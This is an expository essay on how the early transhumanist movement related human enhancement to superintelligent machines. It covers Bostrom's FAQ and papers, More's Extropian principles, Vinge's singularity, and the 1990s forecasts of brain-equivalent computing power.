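# Superintelligence and transhumanism: how the case for superintelligent machines fits with the enhancement of human capacities

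## The two projects and the people who joined them

Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe that people can, and should, use technology to fundamentally improve the human condition, for example by stopping aging or making people far more intelligent than anyone now alive. It took organised form from the late 1980s, largely in California. Many of its early writers also took seriously the prospect that someone would build a machine much more intelligent than any human, perhaps within their own lifetimes. A person can want a longer and healthier life without having an opinion about thinking machines, or expect or dread such machines without wanting to change human beings. But in the 1990s many of the same people discussed both ideas on the same mailing list and wrote both into the same documents.

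### The terms

The most useful of those documents is the *Transhumanist FAQ*. In version 2.1, its editor, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines transhumanism in two parts. The first describes an intellectual and cultural movement whose members affirm "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition through applied reason". They want to do this chiefly through technologies that would end aging and greatly raise intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and they want everyone to have access to them. The second describes a field that studies the consequences and dangers of such technologies and the ethics of developing and using them. Someone who spends a career worrying about these technologies can therefore be doing transhumanist work. Bostrom considers existential risks central to this field, meaning events that would wipe out intelligent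 life or permanently and drastically cripple its potential. One of the examples is a superintelligent machine whose designers carelessly left it indifferent to human welfare.

An older definition has a different emphasis. In 1990 Max More, who first defined transhumanism in its modern sense, described it as a class of philosophies that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" past its present human form, guided by life-promoting values. This wording appears in *What is Transhumanism?*, the third edition of the FAQ. A society of well-meaning machines might still satisfy More's definition after the last human had gone, but it is hard to see how that could improve the human condition.

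*Human enhancement* means raising a person's physical, mental or emotional capacities, or lifespan, beyond the normal human range. A drug that gave a healthy student a better memory than any human has ever had would be an enhancement, whereas one that restores the memory of someone with Alzheimer's disease is a treatment. Enhancement methods include embryo selection, which is choosing which embryo to implant by its genetic score for a trait, and, for adults, brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer.

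Enough enhancement would produce a *posthuman*, a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so far that it is no longer clearly human. For example, a posthuman might never age, choose her own moods, and have an intellect as far above Einstein's as his was above a chimpanzee's. Ordinary humans could still exist alongside posthumans, and Bostrom allows in the FAQ that some posthumans could be wholly synthetic artificial intelligences rather than enhanced humans. A "posthuman future" could therefore be one in which people have grown into something greater or one in which machines have replaced them.

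*Uploading* means copying the structure of a particular brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, breaks the procedure into three steps. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and putting each under a powerful microscope. From the scans they would reconstruct the network of about a hundred billion neurons and combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron behaves. Then they would run the result on a supercomputer. If it worked, a woman who had died at eighty might wake up as software, with her memories and temperament intact, and live in a robot body or a simulated world. Transhumanists disagree about whether she would have survived or only left a very good copy. The upload could keep backups of herself, and on a fast enough machine she would think far more quickly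 than before. Nobody has done this to a human being, but the idea matters here because an upload belongs to both projects, being both an enhanced person and a program.

### What counts as a superintelligence

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and named scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills among the fields. The definition depends only on performance, so the mind could run on one computer, a network of computers or brain tissue in a laboratory dish, and need not be conscious. In August 1998, Bostrom (1998) drafted the FAQ's entry on the subject, *FAQ: superintelligence*, which added "a human brain augmented with extra circuitry" as another candidate. An enhanced human could therefore qualify, and so could an upload. The narrower term *machine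 superintelligence* covers only artificial systems, not enhanced or copied human minds. People who say they hope for superintelligence may have either the broader or the narrower sense in mind.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fails the test. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two reasons: the machine was smart only at chess, and even at chess it was not vastly better than the best humans. Chess programs have since become far better than any human player, so the second reason no longer applies to them, but the first still does.

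The scientific community does not qualify as a superintelligence either, although it can do things that no single scientist could. Bostrom observed that it does worse than one person in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. The same goes for companies. In the 1998 paper he simply denied that such bodies are intellects. By 2003 he argued that they are not integrated enough to be intellects. This claim is more careful but also weaker, because integration comes in degrees, and a group of people and computers that were linked tightly enough might qualify.

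Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist at San Diego State University, had already suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that a large computer network and its users might "wake up" together as a single superhuman mind.

Vinge also distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is of human quality but runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is better in kind. The FAQ makes nearly the same distinction between *weak* and *strong superintelligence*. An upload that runs a thousand times faster than a biological brain would be a weak superintelligence, able to get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would produce any human insight, even after it had lived through a thousand years. Bostrom concludes in the FAQ that there might be kinds of smartness that a human brain,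 as it now is, could not reach at any speed. A mind with those kinds of smartness would be a strong superintelligence.

The example of the dog was familiar on the transhumanists' mailing list. In October 1997 Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked the other members whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was eighteen and had already written an essay on the singularity, replied the same day. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, said the answer depended on the definition of intelligence. It was no if intelligence meant what his essay called smartness, and yes if it meant raw computing power.

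In the FAQ, Bostrom raised his own doubt about the distinction. A person with enough time, patience and paper could work through by hand any calculation that a computer can perform, including, in principle, every step of a greater mind's thinking. This seems to blur the distinction less than one might suppose, since a person can carry out the steps without understanding what they amount to. But it does expose a weakness in the analogy with dogs, which could not follow the instructions at all. The gap between people and a greater mind may differ in kind from the gap between dogs and people, and the dog example cannot settle whether it does.

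*The singularity*, in Vinge's sense, is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence and older ways of predicting the future fail. Suppose that a laboratory builds a machine slightly better than its makers at designing machines. Each later design would be better still and would arrive sooner. The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought that it could bring about, within a century, developments that people had expected to take a million years or never to happen. Other writers use "singularity" more loosely, for any period in which technical progress becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical. Bostrom cautions in the FAQ that sudden change is different from unpredictable change, so an argument for one is not an argument for the other.

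Vinge's 1993 paper, which did the most to spread the idea of the singularity, treated enhancing people and building machines as alternative ways to bring it about. He listed four possibilities: artificial intelligence, computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent, interfaces so intimate that their users would count as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human intellect. He used the term *intelligence amplification* for reaching superhuman intelligence by extending human minds with computers, networks and interfaces. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test, and he wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers.

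### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity could transcend itself as a whole species, but the organised movement dates from 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*, a magazine whose title they meant as the opposite of entropy. More, a philosopher from Britain, had changed his surname from O'Connor to express a wish always to improve. According to The Observer (1995), he was the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. The Extropians' e-mail list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *Extropy Institute information*, a notice to the list, More (1997) included developing artificial intelligence among the Institute's goals, along with extending life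 and augmenting intelligence.

Vinge presented his paper in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped sponsor. His account of the trend in computer hardware relied on Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who had estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, later charted similar exponential growth in other technologies and became the best-known populariser of the singularity.

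In early 1998 Bostrom, then a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. The Extropians leaned libertarian, and some critics found them somewhat cultish. The new association was meant to be open to all political views and academically respectable. Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association* that the association aimed to turn transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline.

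The FAQ grew out of the same concern with respectability. On 5 July 1998 Bostrom (1998), in *Let's do an FAQ!*, asked members of the Extropians' list to send the five questions or objections they heard most often from outsiders, so that the movement could prepare good answers and improve its image. Nine days later Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ: General questions*, added questions on the singularity and uploading, and one on superintelligence that list member Michael Nielsen had proposed. The members worked through the FAQ one section at a time, on the understanding that anything they posted became common property.

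In *The FAQ is completed!* of 20 February 1999, Bostrom (1999) announced a text of more than 15,000 words with at least fifty contributors. He gave particular thanks to Kathryn Aegis, who had edited it, and Anders Sandberg, who had written some of the answers. He also asked his colleagues to take good objections into account rather than evade them with clever rhetoric. The World Transhumanist Association adopted the document in 2001, and by version 2.1, in October 2003, close to a hundred people had contributed. The FAQ is therefore good evidence of what transhumanists could agree to say in public, but weaker evidence of how strongly any one of them believed it, partly because its writers wanted it to make a good impression.

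Yudkowsky helped edit the whole of the second version, though by then his own work had turned to building a superintelligent machine. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to the Extropians list and two others on 1 January 2000, set out the steps needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to carry them out. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July that year. Its stated purpose was to create a self-improving AI that was "Friendly", meaning that it had benevolent goals. The starting point would be a *seed AI*, Yudkowsky's term for an AI that begins below human level and improves its own design.

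A young man who worked on the movement's manual for improving human beings was also, in the same few years, trying to build something that would surpass them. Neither he nor Bostrom seems to have found this odd, and it need not be under the definitions they shared, which allow both a superintelligence and a posthuman to be either a machine or a much-enhanced person. In practice, though, human enhancement and machine superintelligence could compete for money, talent and time, or whichever arrived first could determine what became of the other. Were they a single project, two projects that could help each other, or rivals?

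## Where superintelligent machines stood in the transhumanist programme

The movement's founding texts do not settle whether enhancing humans and building superintelligent machines were one project or two, partly because their writers gave machines three roles. A machine can be a *tool* for enhancement, as when an AI discovers a drug that slows aging. It can be a kind of *posthuman*. Or its arrival can be an *event* that changes everything else, including how far people can enhance themselves. One machine might fill all three roles, but each role is a different reason to want the machine, and a transhumanist who hoped for a tool might be appalled by a machine that succeeded humans without enhancing them.

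### Bostrom's list and the Technology Postulate

In 1998 Bostrom wrote a short introduction to the movement, *What is Transhumanism?* In it he disputed an assumption he found in both futurology and everyday politics, that the human condition is basically constant even though wealth, tools and culture may change. He responded with a list of ten possibilities, and superintelligent machines came first. After them came lifelong emotional well-being, pills that alter personality, space colonisation, molecular nanotechnology (building things to atomic precision), vastly extended lifespans, the extinction of intelligent life, an interconnected world, uploading, and the revival of people frozen after death.

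Extinction is one of the ten entries on the list, so inclusion was not an endorsement. In the entry on mood and personality, Bostrom described what people would gain, but the entry on machines is oddly bare. He defined superintelligence and reported that several commentators thought the hardware and software might arrive within a few decades, but he didn't mention anything such a machine might do for anyone. He also defined superintelligence as a form of artificial intelligence, which excluded the enhanced brains he allowed in his other writing of that year. A newcomer would have seen the superintelligent machine as something that might happen to the world, much like extinction.

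Bostrom's *Technology Postulate* is the hypothesis that several of the listed items, or other changes equally profound, will become feasible within about seventy years and possibly much sooner. It concerns only feasibility, so it could be true even if everyone came to regret the technologies. It also doesn't require thinking machines, because mood control, long lives and space colonies would satisfy it. It is falsifiable, as Bostrom said, but only barely. The deadline falls around 2068, but people could argue for a long time about which other changes are "equally profound".

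Accepting the Postulate does not make someone a transhumanist, since a person could believe it and be horrified by it. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, an April 1998 message to the Extropians' list, Bostrom (1998) tried to put the whole outlook into one sentence. His new version said that technology will dramatically transform the human condition and that it is good to use rational methods to overcome our biological limitations. A superintelligent machine easily fits the forecast, since it could transform human life without altering anyone's biology, but it fits the value only if it helps people overcome their limits.

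Three months later, in his draft of the FAQ's opening questions, Bostrom presented superhuman AI as a cause of human enhancement. He named AI and nanotechnology as the revolutionary prospects, and listed richer emotions, the end of aging, and the gradual replacement of human bodies with synthetic enhancements and computers among their possible consequences. By 2003 he had dropped AI from the formal definition of transhumanism.

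Bostrom took a similar view in a postscript he added to the 1998 introduction in September 2001. He now thought that people's fear of transhumanism was partly legitimate, because in pursuing improvements they could lose what they value most. The aim, he wrote, was "not technology instead of humanity, but technology for humanity". He gave the example of someone who wants the love of one particular living person. A custom-made "lovebot" that produced the same feelings would not supply that love. Technology could at most help create conditions in which it could flourish.

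### Ends and means in the texts of 2003

*Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) gives the clearest ranking of aims. It begins with the enhancement options: longer healthy life, less disease and suffering, and greater intellectual, physical and emotional capacities. Superintelligent machines come later, alongside space colonisation, among the "other transhumanist themes".

The core value in the paper is the opportunity to explore the transhuman and posthuman realms. Bostrom pictured all possible ways of living, thinking, feeling and relating as a large space, with human biology giving access to only a small part of it. A chimpanzee cannot understand what it is like to have human ambitions or a philosophy, and humans may likewise lack access to extremely valuable ways of life. Bostrom set out three basic conditions for exploring these realms: global security, technological progress and wide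 access. He derived ten further values from these.

Machine intelligence appears in the fifth of the ten, "Getting smarter", where Bostrom put it in brackets after getting smarter individually and collectively. He argued that people will need all the wisdom they can get during the move to a posthuman world, and that AI of human level or above could greatly help them search for it. Public debate, study techniques, information markets and memory drugs serve the same purpose in his account. He therefore treats machine intelligence as a fairly indirect tool, which helps people choose well on the way to a further goal.

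Bostrom wrote the first text to alert people to what might be coming, and the second to explain what transhumanists ought to want. A machine can be the most important item in a forecast and still be only a means in an account of values, so the second text does not show that machines had become a lower priority since 1998.

In the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) gave superintelligence its own entry and listed it, along with molecular manufacturing, among the most crucial future technologies. He also described *singularitarianism*, a current within transhumanism whose followers concentrated on technologies that could produce smarter-than-human intelligence, such as AI and brain-computer interfaces. They expected its arrival to be an event comparable in importance to the rise of *Homo sapiens*. Yet in answer to the question of what would happen if transhumanism didn't work, Bostrom wrote that there was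 no single "it" on which everything hinged, and that people who failed to become immortal could still have healthier lives.

In his history of the movement two years later, Bostrom wrote more explicitly that transhumanism does not depend on the feasibility of superintelligence, nanotechnology or uploading. Genetic testing of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, anti-aging medicine and closer links between people and computers could together transform human life. The agenda was to make such options safely available to everyone.

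These statements are consistent. The transhumanist programme could succeed without a superintelligent machine, but if someone built one, it could determine whether the programme succeeded at all. Bostrom included a badly designed superintelligence in his list of existential risks. An enthusiast for memory drugs therefore could not safely ignore AI, although someone building an AI had no similar need to consider memory drugs.

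Bostrom also wrote in the FAQ that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves. He called this a long-term and uncertain goal and offered two routes. One is to upload and then enhance the upload. The other is to augment the biological brain step by step, with drugs, mental techniques, wearable computers, software agents, interfaces and implants. For someone with this ambition, it matters little whether the resulting mind runs on neurons or chips. Since nobody can yet become posthuman, the FAQ's practical advice is more modest. It recommends that readers live healthily, sign up for cryonics, save money for future treatments, support the relevant technologies and help to promote transhumanism.

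### More's Principles and the Declaration

Max More, one of the founders of transhumanism, wrote several versions of his statement of Extropian philosophy and adjusted the place of machines as he revised it. According to *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, from Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association), it was the first comprehensive and explicit statement of transhumanism. Its aims were personal from the start. The 1992 text, republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, begins with the goals of more intelligence, wisdom and personal power, and an unlimited lifespan.

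Machines had a prominent place in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996). More expected people to evolve together with the products of their minds and finally to merge with them. He reported that some Extropians foresaw a Singularity, and he supported research into uploading as a long-term way of conquering death. Version 3.0 (More, 1998) omitted the Singularity and the support for uploading research, and reworded the passage on merging. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) no longer contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" either.

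| | 1996 | 1998 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected union | "merging with our intelligent technology" | "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves" | as in 1998 |
| The Singularity | some Extropians expect it | absent | absent |
| Uploading | a long-term possibility | absent | absent |
| "Artificial intelligence" in the list of technologies that will speed up change | present | present | absent |
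| Whose extropy | no bearer named | any "system" | "a living or organizational system" |

The change of wording about the union is small but meaningful. A merger may turn both parties into something that neither was before, whereas a person who integrates a technology into herself still exists afterwards. In 1998 More added that technology is not an end in itself, and that tools should suit people rather than force people to conform to them. The last row of the table suggests a similar shift. Under the 1998 definition, a world of thriving machines would be rich in extropy even with no one alive in it, but this is much less clear under the 2003 definition.

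More wrote in 1998 that he was deliberately leaving out particular beliefs and technologies, which may be the only reason the Singularity and uploading were dropped. He kept Moravec's *Mind Children*, a book about robots and the future of intelligence, among the ten books he recommended first. "Intelligent agents" also stayed in the 2003 list, so he had hardly turned against clever software. When list members argued about the revisions in October 2000, More defended a different change, from "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress". He explained that the old phrase had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, and that he wanted to stress improvement. The same motive would also explain the new wording about machines, though he did not say so there.

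In 2003 More also distinguished three meanings of "intelligent technology": technology designed intelligently to serve good human purposes, technology with some intelligence of its own, and technology used to make people more intelligent. A superintelligent machine would by definition fit the second meaning, but it would not automatically serve human purposes or make anybody more intelligent.

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) is shorter and more cautious. Bostrom, More, Pearce and Sandberg were among the 22 people who drafted it in 1998, and others revised it later. The version that the board of Humanity+ adopted in March 2009 begins with human potential and the hope of overcoming aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. Artificial intellects appear only in the seventh of its eight articles, listed with humans and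 non-human animals as possible future beings whose well-being counts. Signatories did not promise to build such an intellect, but they would have to care about its well-being if it turned out to be sentient, an obligation nobody has towards a mere tool.

### An upload and an assistant

Suppose a woman uploads her mind at eighty, and over the following years engineers enlarge her memory and add new kinds of reasoning until she is superintelligent. Her case fits all three roles. The scanner and the computer were tools for enhancing her, she is now a posthuman, and the arrival of a mind like hers would be an event for everyone else.

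Whether the programme succeeds for a person who is uploaded depends on whether she survives the process. In an August 1998 draft, Bostrom (1998) wrote that someone who thinks the essence of a person is information might regard the uploaded person's identity as preserved. In the 2003 FAQ, he leaned more firmly towards survival. On a view he called widely accepted, a person survives if her memories, values and dispositions persist and her earlier stages help to cause her later ones. An upload can meet both conditions. He admitted that the view faces difficulties when there are several copies, since it is unclear which of them owns the original person's house.

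The later improvements raise a separate difficulty. Bostrom argued that additions threaten identity less than losses do, and that someone who keeps her most important memories, activities and feelings would not easily cease to exist because she had gained some new abilities. This is convincing for one addition, or for ten, but after many thousands her eighty years of human life might be a tiny part of her mind that she rarely recalls. It is then less clear whether she has grown or something else has grown around her. Bostrom conceded that some ways of being may be possible without being possible for *us*. If hers is one of them, the engineers have in effect made a new mind with a dead woman's memories.

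In his July 1998 draft, Bostrom counted improvements outside the body, such as rapid access to huge networks of ideas, among the things that could make someone posthuman. In 2003 he still named software agents as one means of augmenting a brain, but he insisted that nobody becomes posthuman without radical changes to brain and body. On that view, an AI tool that spends the working day reading papers for a biologist, proposing experiments and checking her arguments could help her become posthuman but could not make her so on its own.

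It also matters whose capacities have increased. While the biologist understands the assistant's suggestions and can tell good ones from bad, it is natural to say that she can do more than before. If she comes to approve experiments she cannot follow, most of the new ability belongs to the machine. She may still be better off. In the FAQ, Bostrom called a change an improvement to the human condition if it gives people more opportunity to shape themselves and their lives according to their informed wishes. A cure she does not understand can meet this standard. But he drew attention to the word "informed", and that condition is harder to meet the less she understands of what the assistant is doing.

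### A machine that was never human

An AI that engineers build from scratch, without copying anyone's brain, is hard to classify. If it became superintelligent, its arrival would be an event and it might be a very good tool, but the texts disagree on whether it would be a posthuman. In the 1998 draft, a posthuman was a "human successor" that somebody had transformed and augmented, but it could also be "completely synthetic". These statements are difficult to reconcile unless the synthetic posthuman is a former human with every part replaced. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom resolved this by accepting wholly synthetic AIs as posthumans. In *Transhumanist Values*, published the same year, he explained "posthuman" as a radically enhanced human, which would exclude them. More's 1996 account would exclude them too, because its posthumans were persons into whom "we" would transform ourselves.

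A programme for improving human beings could arguably count a superintelligent machine as a success in itself, apart from anything it did for people. The best argument for this starts from what transhumanists say is valuable about humans. In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that this value lies in people's aspirations, ideals, experiences and ways of living, not in their shape or biology. He thought it more important to be humane than to be human, and he rejected the idea that moral status depends on species. If this is right, a machine with fine ideals and a rich life has what is valuable about us. Parents do not think their hopes have failed because their daughter is a new person rather than an improved version of themselves. Bostrom came close to this view in *Transhumanist Values*, where he wrote that we may prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile, even if we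 could not become posthuman ourselves. More's 1990 definition supports the argument more strongly, because it refers to continuing the evolution of intelligent life.

This argument applies only to conscious machines, because a superintelligence without consciousness would have no life to go well or badly. It could still be an extremely useful tool, but that is a different kind of success from having a good life.

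However, the programme's stated aim is to give people an opportunity. If engineers built a sentient superintelligence that flourished on its own and left everybody else as they were, the woman of eighty would still be dying, the biologist would be no wiser, and nobody would have more power to shape their own life. By the FAQ's test, the human condition would not have improved. The machine would also fail to meet the requirement of wide access. Bostrom wrote that it is "not enough that the posthuman realm be explored by someone", because ideally everybody should have the chance to become posthuman. He also stated explicitly in the FAQ that the goal is not to replace existing humans with super-beings.

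The second answer fits the texts better. Bostrom was classifying beings when he allowed that a posthuman could be a wholly synthetic AI. It does not follow that making one achieves transhumanists' aims, because their core value is that people have the opportunity to become posthuman, not merely that posthumans exist. Similarly, the Declaration's concern for artificial intellects supports a duty to treat them well, but does not give a reason to create them.

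His remark about future people is harder to dismiss, because it does make the existence of better lives a reason to prefer one future to another. He probably had enhanced descendants in mind, but the argument does not depend on descent. The paper also uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value as an example, and that theory might decide the matter. It holds that something is a value for you if, when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible, you would want to want it. Bostrom used this to argue that posthuman values could already be ours without our knowing it. In the same way, the flourishing of machines that were never human could already be one of our values. That depends on what people would want if they knew such lives closely, and no such lives existed in 2003.

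## The early case that superintelligent machines could be built soon

Whether anybody could build a superintelligent machine was a question of engineering, and in the late 1990s Bostrom thought the answer might come soon. He gave his reasons in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he dated December 1997, revised in October 1998 and kept adding postscripts to until 2008. Bostrom wanted to outline the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. The case has four premises:

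1. Computers will soon match the processing power of the human brain.
2. Researchers can get the software by finding out how the brain learns and imitating it.
3. Once AI reaches human level, superintelligence will follow quickly.
4. People will choose to build it.

None of these requires anyone to enhance a human being. A person who thought the whole transhumanist programme foolish could accept all four.

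### How much computing a brain does

To estimate when computers would match the brain, Bostrom first estimated the brain's computing power. He multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron (the junctions across which neurons pass signals), 10² signals a second at each synapse, and 5 bits of information in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations a second. Counting each bit as one operation is a convention. Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

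He took his lower figure from Moravec, who had spent years writing vision programs for robots. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, because its job is fairly simple and similar to what robot vision programs do. The retina has about a million output fibres, each signalling edges or movement in a small patch of the image, and it processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections, ten times a second, at 100 instructions each, comes to 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

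The last step, in which Moravec scaled up by volume, is doubtful. By his figures the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would have given 10¹², a hundred times less. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he had used neuron counts in the 1980s and switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also offered Deep Blue as a check. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov applied, so the check adds little.

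Both figures have held up reasonably well. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software. He gave less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because it differs from the rest of the brain, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

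Bostrom's lower and upper figures for the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, but this changes his forecast by only ten to fifteen years. If the computing power of machines doubles every twelve to eighteen months, that is long enough for ten doublings, which increase it about a thousandfold.

### The hardware forecast

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom extrapolated from that speed using Moore's law, which he took to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months, though the latest data suggested twelve. The table shows the calculation and compares the results with his published dates.

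| Figure for the brain | Doublings needed | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Bostrom's dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 | passed by 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015–2024 | passed by 2020 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015–2024 | passed by 2020 |

His upper dates are a year or two later than the rounded figure implies. They fit the unrounded figure almost exactly, so he presumably used that.

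In his postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. By 2020, according to Carlsmith, the Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷. These figures imply that, starting from December 1997, speeds doubled every twelve and a half months up to 2005 and every fifteen months up to 2020. The machines' makers counted a particular kind of arithmetic, while Bostrom used "operations" more loosely, but even a twofold difference between the two measures would move a date by only one doubling period.

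This is a good result for a forecast of more than twenty years, and better than Bostrom had reason to expect. He thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012, and all the dates in his upper range were later than that. For those later years he relied on the various ways engineers might keep improving hardware, such as stacking chips, using new materials and running many processors in parallel. Moravec was more confident. He recalled that experienced engineers had published many articles in the mid-1970s explaining why chips were near their limit, and that progress then sped up.

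However, the forecast was about computers, so its success does not confirm the figures for the brain. Blue Gene/L could not do what a person can do, and nobody could tell from its speed alone whether it lacked the right software or whether matching the brain takes far more than 10¹⁴ operations per second.

### Software from the brain

AI researchers had disagreed for decades about whether the field lacked computing power or ideas. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought those computers were far too weak even for vision. Bostrom agreed with Moravec and explained AI's poor record the same way. He argued that researchers had worked for years with about as much computing power as an insect's brain and had achieved roughly insect-level intelligence.

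He still needed to show where the software would come from. He proposed giving a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable starting structure, connecting it to cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and letting it learn as a child does. He didn't expect people to write the software by hand, as the team behind CYC, a huge encyclopedia of common-sense facts and rules, had been trying to do for over a decade.

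This approach would fail if each human ability depended on an intricate, inborn circuit, because researchers would have to copy them all. Bostrom's best evidence against that was the flexibility of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain responsible for most higher thinking. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille by touch. He added that the cortex looks much the same from region to region, and that our ancestors pulled ahead of other apes too quickly for much detailed knowledge to have evolved in it. A few general learning rules, perhaps only two or three, might therefore produce most human abilities. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about fifteen years, by 2012.

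Bostrom took from brain science a target for the hardware, some evidence that general learning rules would suffice, and a timetable. He took nothing comparable from human enhancement. He mentioned brain-chip interfaces and more selective drugs only as tools for studying the brain. He introduced uploading in the paper's 2005 postscript, as an extreme form of imitating the brain.

Bostrom was least successful in choosing between learning methods. Most practical neural networks of the time learned by *backpropagation*, which works backwards from a network's error on an example to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. It also needed someone to specify the correct output for every example, which seemed impractical outside narrow tasks.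 He preferred *Hebbian learning*, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. In the December version, he called it "perfectly scaleable" (Bostrom 1997). A year later he wrote only that it might scale better and would probably need help from learning by reward.

Backpropagation was the method that succeeded, in networks vastly larger than those he had in mind. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so no person has to specify it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

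Bostrom was right that a general learning method with plenty of data could replace most hand-coding, and that reward would play a part in it. But he was wrong about which method would scale, and he overestimated how much had to come from neuroscience first, since engineers developed a method that scaled without working out how the brain learns.

Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level mind but not to train one, a gap in the argument that is easier to see now. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. For a crude estimate, suppose a machine learns like a child for twenty years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds. This would take about 6 × 10²² operations at Moravec's figure for the brain and 6 × 10²⁵ at Bostrom's upper one. Blue Gene/L would have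 needed almost eight years for the first and more than seven thousand for the second. Even with perfect software, the hardware of 2005 might have been far too slow to train such a machine.

For comparison, Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The resemblance to the upper estimate may be a coincidence, since these models read far more than any child and experience far less. Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than added computing power has. This partly supports McCarthy's side of the old dispute, though Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource.

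### The doubts of 1998

Bostrom gave several reasons why human-level AI would soon lead to superintelligence. AIs would help build better AIs. Even if their software never improved, each doubling of hardware speed would make them think twice as fast, and a few doublings would produce a weak superintelligence. One AI could also copy another's skills instead of learning them from scratch, as every human must. Funding would rise because further improvements would be worth much more.

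Other people in the same circle had already begun to question this kind of reasoning. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity, and 13 did, including Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky. Vinge replied to each, and in September they and anyone else interested argued about the idea for two weeks on the Extropians' list.

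More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he did not expect superintelligence to follow easily. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists had not built anything smarter. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and institutions. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

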